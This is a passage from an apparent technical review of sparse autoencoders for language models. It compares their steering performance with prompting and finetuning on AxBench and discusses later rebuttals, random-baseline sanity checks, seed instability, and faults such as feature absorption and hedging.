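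Most of the other methods learned from examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and ordinary answers from Gemma served as 72 counterexamples. The simplest method, DiffMean, subtracts one group's average activation from the other's:

$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^+}\mathbf{h} \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{\mathbf{h}\in H^-}\mathbf{h}$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sets of activation vectors from answers with and without the concept. To steer the model, the researchers added $\alpha\mathbf{w}$ to its activations as it generated text, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They steered with SAEs the same way, using the latent's decoder direction as $\mathbf{w}$.

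Steering has no effect if its strength, $\alpha$, is too low, and the model writes nonsense if it is too high. For each concept and steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions, chose the strength that worked best, and measured its performance on five other instructions.

A language model judged the answers. It gave each one a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

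$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{I} + \dfrac{1}{F}}$$

If any mark is 0, the score is 0. If a steered model gives a fluent and helpful answer that never mentions the concept, its marks are 0, 2 and 2. The answer scores 0, although the ordinary average of those marks is 1.33. An answer that just repeats the word "bridge" also scores 0, because it is neither fluent nor helpful. Marks of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 1, and marks of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5.

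SAE steering averaged 0.165. No combination of marks gives a score between 0 and 1, so at least five in six of its answers must have failed completely on one of the three criteria.

| Method | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning that learns an edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | Changes all the model's weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
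| LoRA | Finetuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | Difference between two average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE | The latent whose description names the concept | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | The latent that best separates the labelled examples | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | The direction a dense probe has learned | 0.098 |

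Three other methods scored between 0.026 and 0.127. Prompting averaged about 1.07 on the larger model and about 0.71 on the smaller one. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only steering vector that scored close to finetuning.

The steering ranking differed from the detection ranking. On the same concepts, the dense linear probe had a detection AUROC of 0.940 and the SAE latents 0.695, but the SAE latents were better for steering. SAE-A, which used labelled data to choose latents, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering score was slightly lower. Evidently, the latents that detect a concept well are not always the ones that make a model talk about it.

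Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor result was partly due to the latents' descriptions. They noted that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss broader ideas, and wondered whether SAEs would do better with better descriptions. Most later rebuttals developed some version of this point.

### Latents that recognise and latents that produce

Two months after DeepMind's post, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) argued that AxBench had used many latents that could not steer at all. A latent's description usually reflects the texts that activate it, but its effect on the model's output can be quite different.

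To measure the difference, they first used the logit lens, an older interpretability method, to find the tokens each latent promotes. The logit lens treats a direction in activation space as if it were the model's final state and reads off the tokens it would make most likely. They applied it to each latent's decoder direction and kept the top 20 tokens, which they called $\ell$.

The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the latent. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the latent was most active in a sample of sentences, then

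$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures what happens when someone turns the latent up. The researchers gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and looked at its predictions for the next token, with and without a strong boost to the latent. In each case, they found the token from $\ell$ that the model ranked highest and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

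where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the boost minus $P$ without it. Because the vocabulary is very large, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is therefore roughly the extra probability that the boost gives to one of the latent's own tokens.

Two latents from Gemma 2 show the contrast. One, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues boosted it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it by a suitable amount made the model describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

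The researchers calculated both scores for 100 random latents in every layer of the two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did were awkward for steering. One latent for "contact", for example, made the model write "lenses" over and over.

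Arad and colleagues then dropped latents with low output scores and found that the rest steered better. Their first test was partly circular, because it counted how often the steered text contained tokens from $\ell$, the same list that the output score uses. AxBench was a fairer test, since its judge checks for the described concept without using the list. They ran it on Gemma 2 9B and compared their scores with those in the original AxBench paper.

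| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original score | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original score | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original score | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's abstract says that filtering improves SAE steering two to three times, but this is true only relative to the original scores. The researchers' own unfiltered run is a better baseline. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the total rise came from rerunning the test.

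Arad and colleagues could not fully explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than those in the original paper. They had drawn different instructions from the same datasets, because the original sample was not public, and they suggested that the judge might also be unstable. Either factor could have raised the other methods' scores too, but Arad and colleagues took those scores from the original paper without rerunning the methods. Their claim that SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore uncertain. Even their unfiltered SAE came within 0.014 of ReFT-r1 there, although it was far behind in the original paper.

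The filter also changes which concepts the benchmark covers, because AxBench ties each concept to one latent and dropping a latent drops its concept. The filtered average covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for prompting and finetuning cover all 500. If the remaining concepts are easier, perhaps because they are about single common words like "hair", the other methods would do better on them too. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents in the random sample, and the best AxBench scores came with a threshold ten times higher.

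The filter is still useful because it needs no labelled data and only one run of the model for each latent, so a developer can find out with little compute which latents are worth trying. But if the developer wants to steer towards a particular concept, its latent may fail the test, and the output score does not identify a replacement.

### Steering towards reasoning

In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) tried to steer Gemma 2 models towards more useful behaviour than mentioning hair, namely solving maths problems step by step and following formatting rules. The main alternative to sparse autoencoders was again a difference between average activations, this time on prompts with and without worked examples or an instruction.

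Xie listed the latents most active on the last token of each kind of prompt, then removed any that appeared on both lists. This excluded latents, such as those for punctuation and programming, that were active whatever the instruction was. Xie then steered with one of the remaining latents at a time.

Constant steering made the models repeat themselves on maths problems ("Since Since Since"), so Xie reduced the strength as the answer went on. At token $t$, the strength was

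$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

where $\omega$ and $k$ control how quickly it falls. With $\omega = 0.5$, $k = 3$ and a starting strength of 400, for example, it drops to 50 by the third token and to about 2 by the tenth. The latent gets the answer started and then has little further influence.

SAE steering did better than steering with the activation difference in seven of eight comparisons, across two models and four sets of maths problems. The exception was the 9B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the model scored 52.2% with the SAE, 58.7% with the activation difference and 22.4% without steering. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, SAE steering scored 70.8%, while the activation difference scored 56.0%, lower than without steering.

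However, Xie also tried the much simpler method of supplying one word for the model to continue from. Using "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one gave results less than one percentage point from those of the SAE latents in seven of the eight cases. In the other, the SAE did 2.5 points better. The latents appear to have worked mainly by changing how the answer began. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt beat every form of steering by a wide margin, reaching 69.7% on GSM8K with the larger model.

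The formatting results were mixed. The activation difference produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best SAE latent. An SAE latent did best at producing answers in capital letters, with 81.6%, compared with 70.1% for a direct instruction and 65.5% for the activation difference. Neuronpedia described this latent as one for rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the descriptions for "capital letters" would not have found it. Such agreements often contain passages in capitals, which may explain the effect.

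Xie's results show that an SAE latent can beat an activation difference on some practical tasks, and that a latent's description can be a poor guide to what the latent does. They do not show that AxBench's ranking was wrong, because Xie did not use AxBench.

### Better labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen went further than Arad and colleagues and replaced the descriptions themselves. The title of their paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, is a reply to the subtitle of AxBench.

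They took their labels from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where people tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and matched tags to latents in Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which a latent is active. If the share is above a threshold, count this as a prediction that the post has a certain tag.
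2. Score how well these predictions match the actual tags, using the threshold that works best.
3. Drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts, and latents with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum.

The match score is a version of F1 that does not depend on how common a tag is:

$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

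$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent identifies, $FN$ is the number it misses, and $FP$ is the number of untagged posts it wrongly identifies. $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a constant the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so one false positive counts as much as ten missed posts. This weighting favours latents that are active on a large share of a post only when the post is about the topic.

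To test each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the latent at 20 strengths on 20 instructions and used AxBench's judge to check for the tag. They used some of the instructions to choose the strength and the rest to measure the score, and repeated this with different splits. For several forums, the average score was about as high as the one AxBench had reported for LoRA, but prompting was still clearly better.

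Because they had tuned the method by hand on layer 32 with seven of the forums, they held out layer 17 and the other four forums for a later check. They also compared their chosen latents with random ones, using Neuronpedia's descriptions for both. The chosen latents still steered better, so the improvement did not come only from simpler labels.

The comparison with LoRA is much weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen copied LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on producing 500 concepts sampled from Neuronpedia's list. They tested the SAE only on topics that some latent already matched unusually well. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents, and the test included at most 50 pairs per forum. Their test therefore measures how well an SAE's most promising latents can steer, whereas AxBench tests whether an SAE can steer towards a concept on a given list.

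The prompting results are direct evidence that the new topics were easier. Prompting was the only competing method that Jørgensen and Hansen reran, and its score also rose clearly with the Stack Exchange labels. They suggested that the model interpreted simpler labels more accurately. LoRA might well have improved for the same reason, in which case matching its old score would not show that a method performs as well as LoRA on the new topics.

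Their title is accurate only in a narrow sense. The SAEs scored close to LoRA and above the old score for DiffMean, a simple baseline, but DiffMean's score also comes from the original concepts. The abstract is more cautious and calls the SAEs "close to on par" with LoRA. They also wrote that their steering was "not fully competitive with prompting".

The method also needs thousands of tagged posts, although SAEs had been attractive for steering because they needed no labelled data. With that many examples of a topic, a researcher could instead calculate an activation difference or finetune the model, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their method with either. They thought their work was mainly useful for research, where successful steering can confirm that a latent's label is correct, and they described steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

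Their results support that description. With the new labels, SAE steering scored close to prompting on including the concept. Most of the remaining gap must therefore have come from the scores for fluency and following instructions.

### Finding the right strength

Jørgensen and Hansen's second explanation for AxBench's low scores was that the benchmark had used a single strength for all latents, whereas they tuned it for each one. But Wu and colleagues wrote that in AxBench they had chosen the strength separately for every concept. The real difference was that Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths instead of 14 and based each choice on 15 instructions instead of five, which would make a bad choice less likely.

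Steering strength is difficult to set even for a single latent. One experimenter tried to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model by making Llama 3.1 8B Instruct obsessed with the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 11, the model produced gibberish when asked who it was, but when asked for business ideas, it needed about that much strength to mention the tower at all. The best strength overall was about half the usual length of the activation vectors at that layer, and only a narrow range around it worked.

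In this case, the experimenter had picked the latent by hand, and the texts that activated it were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. With the steering strength tuned, the latent averaged 0.44 on a scale like AxBench's, while an instruction to mention the tower averaged 1.67. Holding the latent at a fixed value, as Anthropic had done, worked better than adding to it, although Wu and colleagues had found the opposite with Gemma. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower latents at once was hardly better than using one. The experiment covered only one concept in one model, but it suggests that a good latent and a carefully tuned strength are not enough to match a prompt.

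### Do readable latents steer better?

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most readable SAEs are also the best for steering. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and presented the study at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

They scored each SAE's readability with an automated test of its latents' descriptions, much like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. They then measured steering with AxBench's procedure, using 100 described latents from each SAE. To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, −1 if they disagree on every pair and 0 if they are unrelated.

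Across all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more readable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared among the least sparse. This seems to favour sparse SAEs for steering, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference with their labels.

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no power to steer were blurring the picture, so they looked for a better way to choose. Their measure is the change in the model's confidence when a latent is turned up. In the version that worked best, confidence depends only on the probability $p_{\max}$ of the most likely next token:

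$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{steered}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{normal}}$$

$\Delta C$ is about −0.69 if turning up a latent raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and about 0.69 if it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3. The researchers picked latents with large changes and kept whichever direction steered better. Unlike the output score, this measure takes no account of which tokens the latent promotes.

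| AxBench-style steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues reported that their method improved on the output score by 52.52%. That figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The improvement relative to the output score itself is about 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. These figures may still overstate the improvement, because the researchers tried several groups of latents for each SAE and reported the group with the best steering score.

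Once they had selected latents in this way, the correlation between readability and steering performance almost vanished, with Kendall's τ falling to 0.082, which was not statistically different from zero. An SAE's readability is therefore not a reliable guide to how well it will steer. The researchers still thought descriptions were valuable for other purposes, such as filtering data.

Labelled data may not solve the selection problem either. In August 2026, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reported that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to find ones that produce it. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues saw with SAE-A. The proposed cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several latents. Latents whose directions were close to that of a trained probe steered about equally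 well, so a method that keeps only the top-scoring ones may leave out useful parts of the concept.

### How much the choice of latents explains

Poor selection of latents partly explains AxBench's negative result. Wang and colleagues trained their own SAEs and found that selecting latents by output score raised steering scores by 70% to 80% on all three models. Arad and colleagues had found a similar gain at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

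Filtering explains more of the gap with some rival methods than with others. The table below starts from Arad and colleagues' unfiltered run, so it counts only the filter's effect and leaves out the unexplained rise in score from rerunning the test.

| Share of the gap that filtering closed, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to LoRA | 82% | 43% |
| Gap to prompting | 32% | 12% |

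These shares are probably too high because the filter dropped difficult concepts for the SAE, while the scores for LoRA and prompting still come from the full list. Poor selection may therefore explain around half of the gap to LoRA, but it explains at most a third of the gap to prompting. None of the later methods made SAEs match prompting on AxBench's measure, even when the researchers could choose which latents to test.

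Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Steering would be more useful where instructions fail, for example when a user is trying to talk the model out of them, but these studies did not test that. A fair comparison with finetuning would also require researchers to rerun LoRA and DiffMean on only the concepts whose latents pass the filter.

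## Tests against random baselines and attempts to repair SAEs

Researchers who studied steering disagreed about which latents to use, but they all assumed that latents correspond to something inside the model. In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on artificial data whose true structure they knew. They then compared SAEs trained on real language models with versions in which random numbers replaced part of what an SAE normally learns. Other researchers treated the faults of SAEs as fixable and proposed new designs.

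### Artificial data with known features

For the artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions $\mathbf{f}_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and called them features. They built each artificial activation vector by adding up a few of them:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is not, and $c_i$ is its strength. An average vector contained about 20 features. The researchers gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. For each feature, they then measured the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the nearest latent. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

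When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE designs learned almost none of them. One was BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8, although the reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data. The older TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features, which the authors attributed to its stricter limit on active latents.

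Real concepts differ widely in how common they are, so the researchers also made data in which features appeared in anywhere from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this data. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The first abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recover "only 9% of true features" and concluded that they do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The authors later limited the 9% figure to three of the four designs, and now conclude only that current tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

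These percentages count a feature that appears once in 300,000 vectors the same as one that appears once in 16. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE that learns only common features can describe much of the data, though the rare ones matter to someone looking for a rare behaviour. Differences in frequency cannot excuse the results for the equally common features, of which three designs found almost none.

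### SAEs with random parts

For real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests of an SAE's quality. Korznikov and colleagues asked how much an SAE has to learn to pass them. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions on the same activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

- In the frozen-decoder version, each latent's direction is a random vector that never changes. The encoder still learns when the latent should be active.
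- In the soft-frozen version, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine which inputs a latent responds to. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the latent's direction.

The researchers based the soft-frozen version on an observation from ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its directions had barely moved.

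They then ran the usual tests. To test interpretability, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 latents and then use the description to identify which texts in a set activated it. Half of the texts did. For probing, a classifier used one or five latents to recognise concepts such as a person's profession or a text's language. For causal editing, the researchers copied latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

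| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on interpretability and the trained SAE scored 0.90, where random guessing would score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

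The abstract says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which fell far behind in editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen version, which did worse in probing. The researchers repeated the tests on another layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, with two SAE designs and different kinds of random starting vectors. Trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on editing and single-latent probing, but in only 2 of 12 against the soft-frozen version. With three training runs per version, small differences would have been hard to detect.

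The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction at the edge of its permitted range has the form

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{d}_0$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{v}$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{v}$, so a latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept's true direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that such an SAE has practically no chance of being able to reach an arbitrary concept's exact direction. That is correct, but its latents can still learn a lot about the concept. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, single-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence for their case.

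Both versions that restrict the decoder still train the encoder. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Freezing the encoder is therefore the more severe restriction for these two tests, and the version with a frozen encoder scored well below the trained SAE.

The editing test also has a weakness. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails on the target fact and preserves all the others. On Llama 3 8B, one collapsed baseline explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet scored 0.485 in editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The near-ties on Llama and on Gemma's layer 19, where every version scored around 0.5, are therefore weak evidence about SAEs.

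The experiments support the authors' later conclusion better than their first one. The authors describe the work as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and ask anyone who proposes a new SAE design to train the three baselines alongside it.

No direct published rebuttal is known. The closest is a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which accepts that SAEs can score well on these tests even if training changes their directions little. It also cites a test in which Makelov and colleagues used latents to control a well-studied mechanism that a language model uses to work out who received something, as in "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". A frozen decoder did not pass this test, and trained SAEs did markedly better. This suggests that tests based on a known mechanism are harder to pass by luck than tests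 based on general scores.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) introduced a baseline dictionary of 16,000 concepts, built without any training from the model's unembedding matrix. This matrix turns the model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. In sparse probing, the dictionary kept 92–100% of the above-chance accuracy of a Gemma Scope SAE of about the same size. Its directions are not random, because the model learned the matrix. But if they work nearly as well as an SAE, good probing scores are weak evidence that the SAE has found anything beyond the model's vocabulary.

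### SAEs trained on untrained models

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE. A year earlier, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had randomised the language model instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The copies could not predict text, so they contained no learned concepts for the SAEs to find.

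The researchers scored automatic descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. In many settings, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. In a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation Heap and colleagues considered is that the sparse structure comes from the text, and a random network mostly preserves it. This is easy to see for a single random layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, so is the output:

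$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,(W\mathbf{f}_j)$$

The layer changes the directions but not the amounts $a_j$, so an SAE can find the same properties of the text on either side of the layer. Real layers are not purely linear, and random networks might also create sparse structure of their own. Heap and colleagues did not determine the cause.

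They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in the random copies responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A latent for a single word is easy to describe accurately whether or not the model has learned anything, and an average score mixes these simple latents with more abstract ones. The first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, sounded like a criticism of SAEs. The ICLR 2026 version uses the later title, which is about the metrics.

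According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, SAE researchers including Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks responded informally that the results were valid but partly a product of the automatic description method. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs extracted considerably more structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues doubted that this carries over to language, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the data, whereas most words and topics are.

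### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE revealed the one true set of concepts in a model, training it twice should give the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

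Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents each, shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared latents were hard to describe, but some were readable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An SAE can therefore miss readable concepts that another training run would have found.

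Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap. Older designs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK. The authors concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activations but doesn't give a complete list of the model's concepts. They also learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, so agreement between them may partly reflect their shared starting point.

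The loss of consistency matters less if the latents that vary are unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Most latents had a match in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

The researchers called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%. Switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

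The unstable latents also turned out to share something across seeds. Individually they differed, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns four directions at right angles, $\mathbf{e}_1$ to $\mathbf{e}_4$, and another learns

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3+\mathbf{e}_4),\quad \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_1+\mathbf{e}_2-\mathbf{e}_3-\mathbf{e}_4),\quad \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_2+\mathbf{e}_3-\mathbf{e}_4),\quad \tfrac12(\mathbf{e}_1-\mathbf{e}_2-\mathbf{e}_3+\mathbf{e}_4)$$

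No direction in one set has a similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so a test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared latents. Yet the two sets span the same four-dimensional space. In such a region, the question of which latents are real may have no answer.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from several SAEs and built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones and scored competitively on SAEBench.

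### Absorption, hedging and the wrong L0

David Chanin and several co-authors have done the most to explain the known faults of SAEs. DeepMind's team recommended this kind of work to people who stayed with the method, but Chanin and his co-authors had started it before DeepMind's post.

Feature absorption is the best-known flaw in SAEs. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as orthogonal unit vectors $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$. When the model reads "short", its activation is $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this activation. If the "short" latent points along $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$ instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the "starts with S" latent can stay off. Training favours this arrangement because the reconstruction is equally good and the sparsity penalty is lower. The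 "starts with S" latent still activates on "sand" and "seven", so its top examples look fine even though it stays off for "short".

In *A is for Absorption*, first released in 2024, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues measured absorption using the first letters of words, because they could check the right answer for every token. They found latents that seemed to stand for a letter but failed to respond to some words beginning with it. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity was not enough to solve the problem.

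An SAE with too few latents can mix separate but correlated concepts into one latent, a fault called feature hedging. Suppose that half of all texts about wine mention France, that no other texts do, and that the SAE has room for a wine latent but not a France latent. If the wine latent points only at wine, the reconstruction misses France in half of the texts about wine. With directions of length 1, the average squared error on those texts is 0.5. If the latent points at wine plus half of France, the reconstruction is off by half a unit every time, and the average squared error falls to 0.25. Training therefore mixes some of France into the wine latent.

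Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso described how a single latent can mix two concepts in *Feature Hedging* (2025), using toy models and SAEs trained on language models. They found that this mixing was worse in narrower SAEs, and suspected that it was one of the main reasons SAEs do worse than methods trained with labels. This is plausible, since a probe on a mixed latent would confuse the two concepts on new data, but it remains a hypothesis.

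A wrong L0 can make an SAE mix concepts even when it has enough latents. Suppose two concepts, A and B, appear together in 80% of texts, and each appears alone in 10%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time (an L0 of 1). If one latent stands for A and the other for B, the SAE must leave out a concept whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.80. If one latent stands for A and the other for the two combined, the only error is on texts that contain B alone, and the average falls to 0.05, so minimizing error favors merging the two concepts.

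In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported that an L0 that is too high also causes mixing. They proposed a way to estimate the right L0, and it worked in toy models. In SAEs for language models, their estimate matched the L0 at which sparse probing worked best. By this measure, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. This may explain why less sparse SAEs worked better for probing in several of the earlier comparisons.

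None of these faults can explain why SAEs failed on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. The number of latents and the L0 were both right, and the features appeared independently of one another, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Adding latents to an SAE reduces hedging but can increase absorption, because a larger SAE has more latents specific enough to absorb general ones. In 2025, Bussmann, Nabeshima, Karvonen and Nanda published Matryoshka SAEs, a design intended to avoid this trade-off. The work was not independent of DeepMind, because Nanda was involved.

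A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each including all the latents of the smaller ones. Training requires every dictionary to rebuild the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. In the "short" example, the small dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". Leaving the S latent off would give that dictionary a squared error of 2, and switching it on reduces the error to 1. The S latent now has a reason to respond to "short" whatever the larger dictionaries contain.

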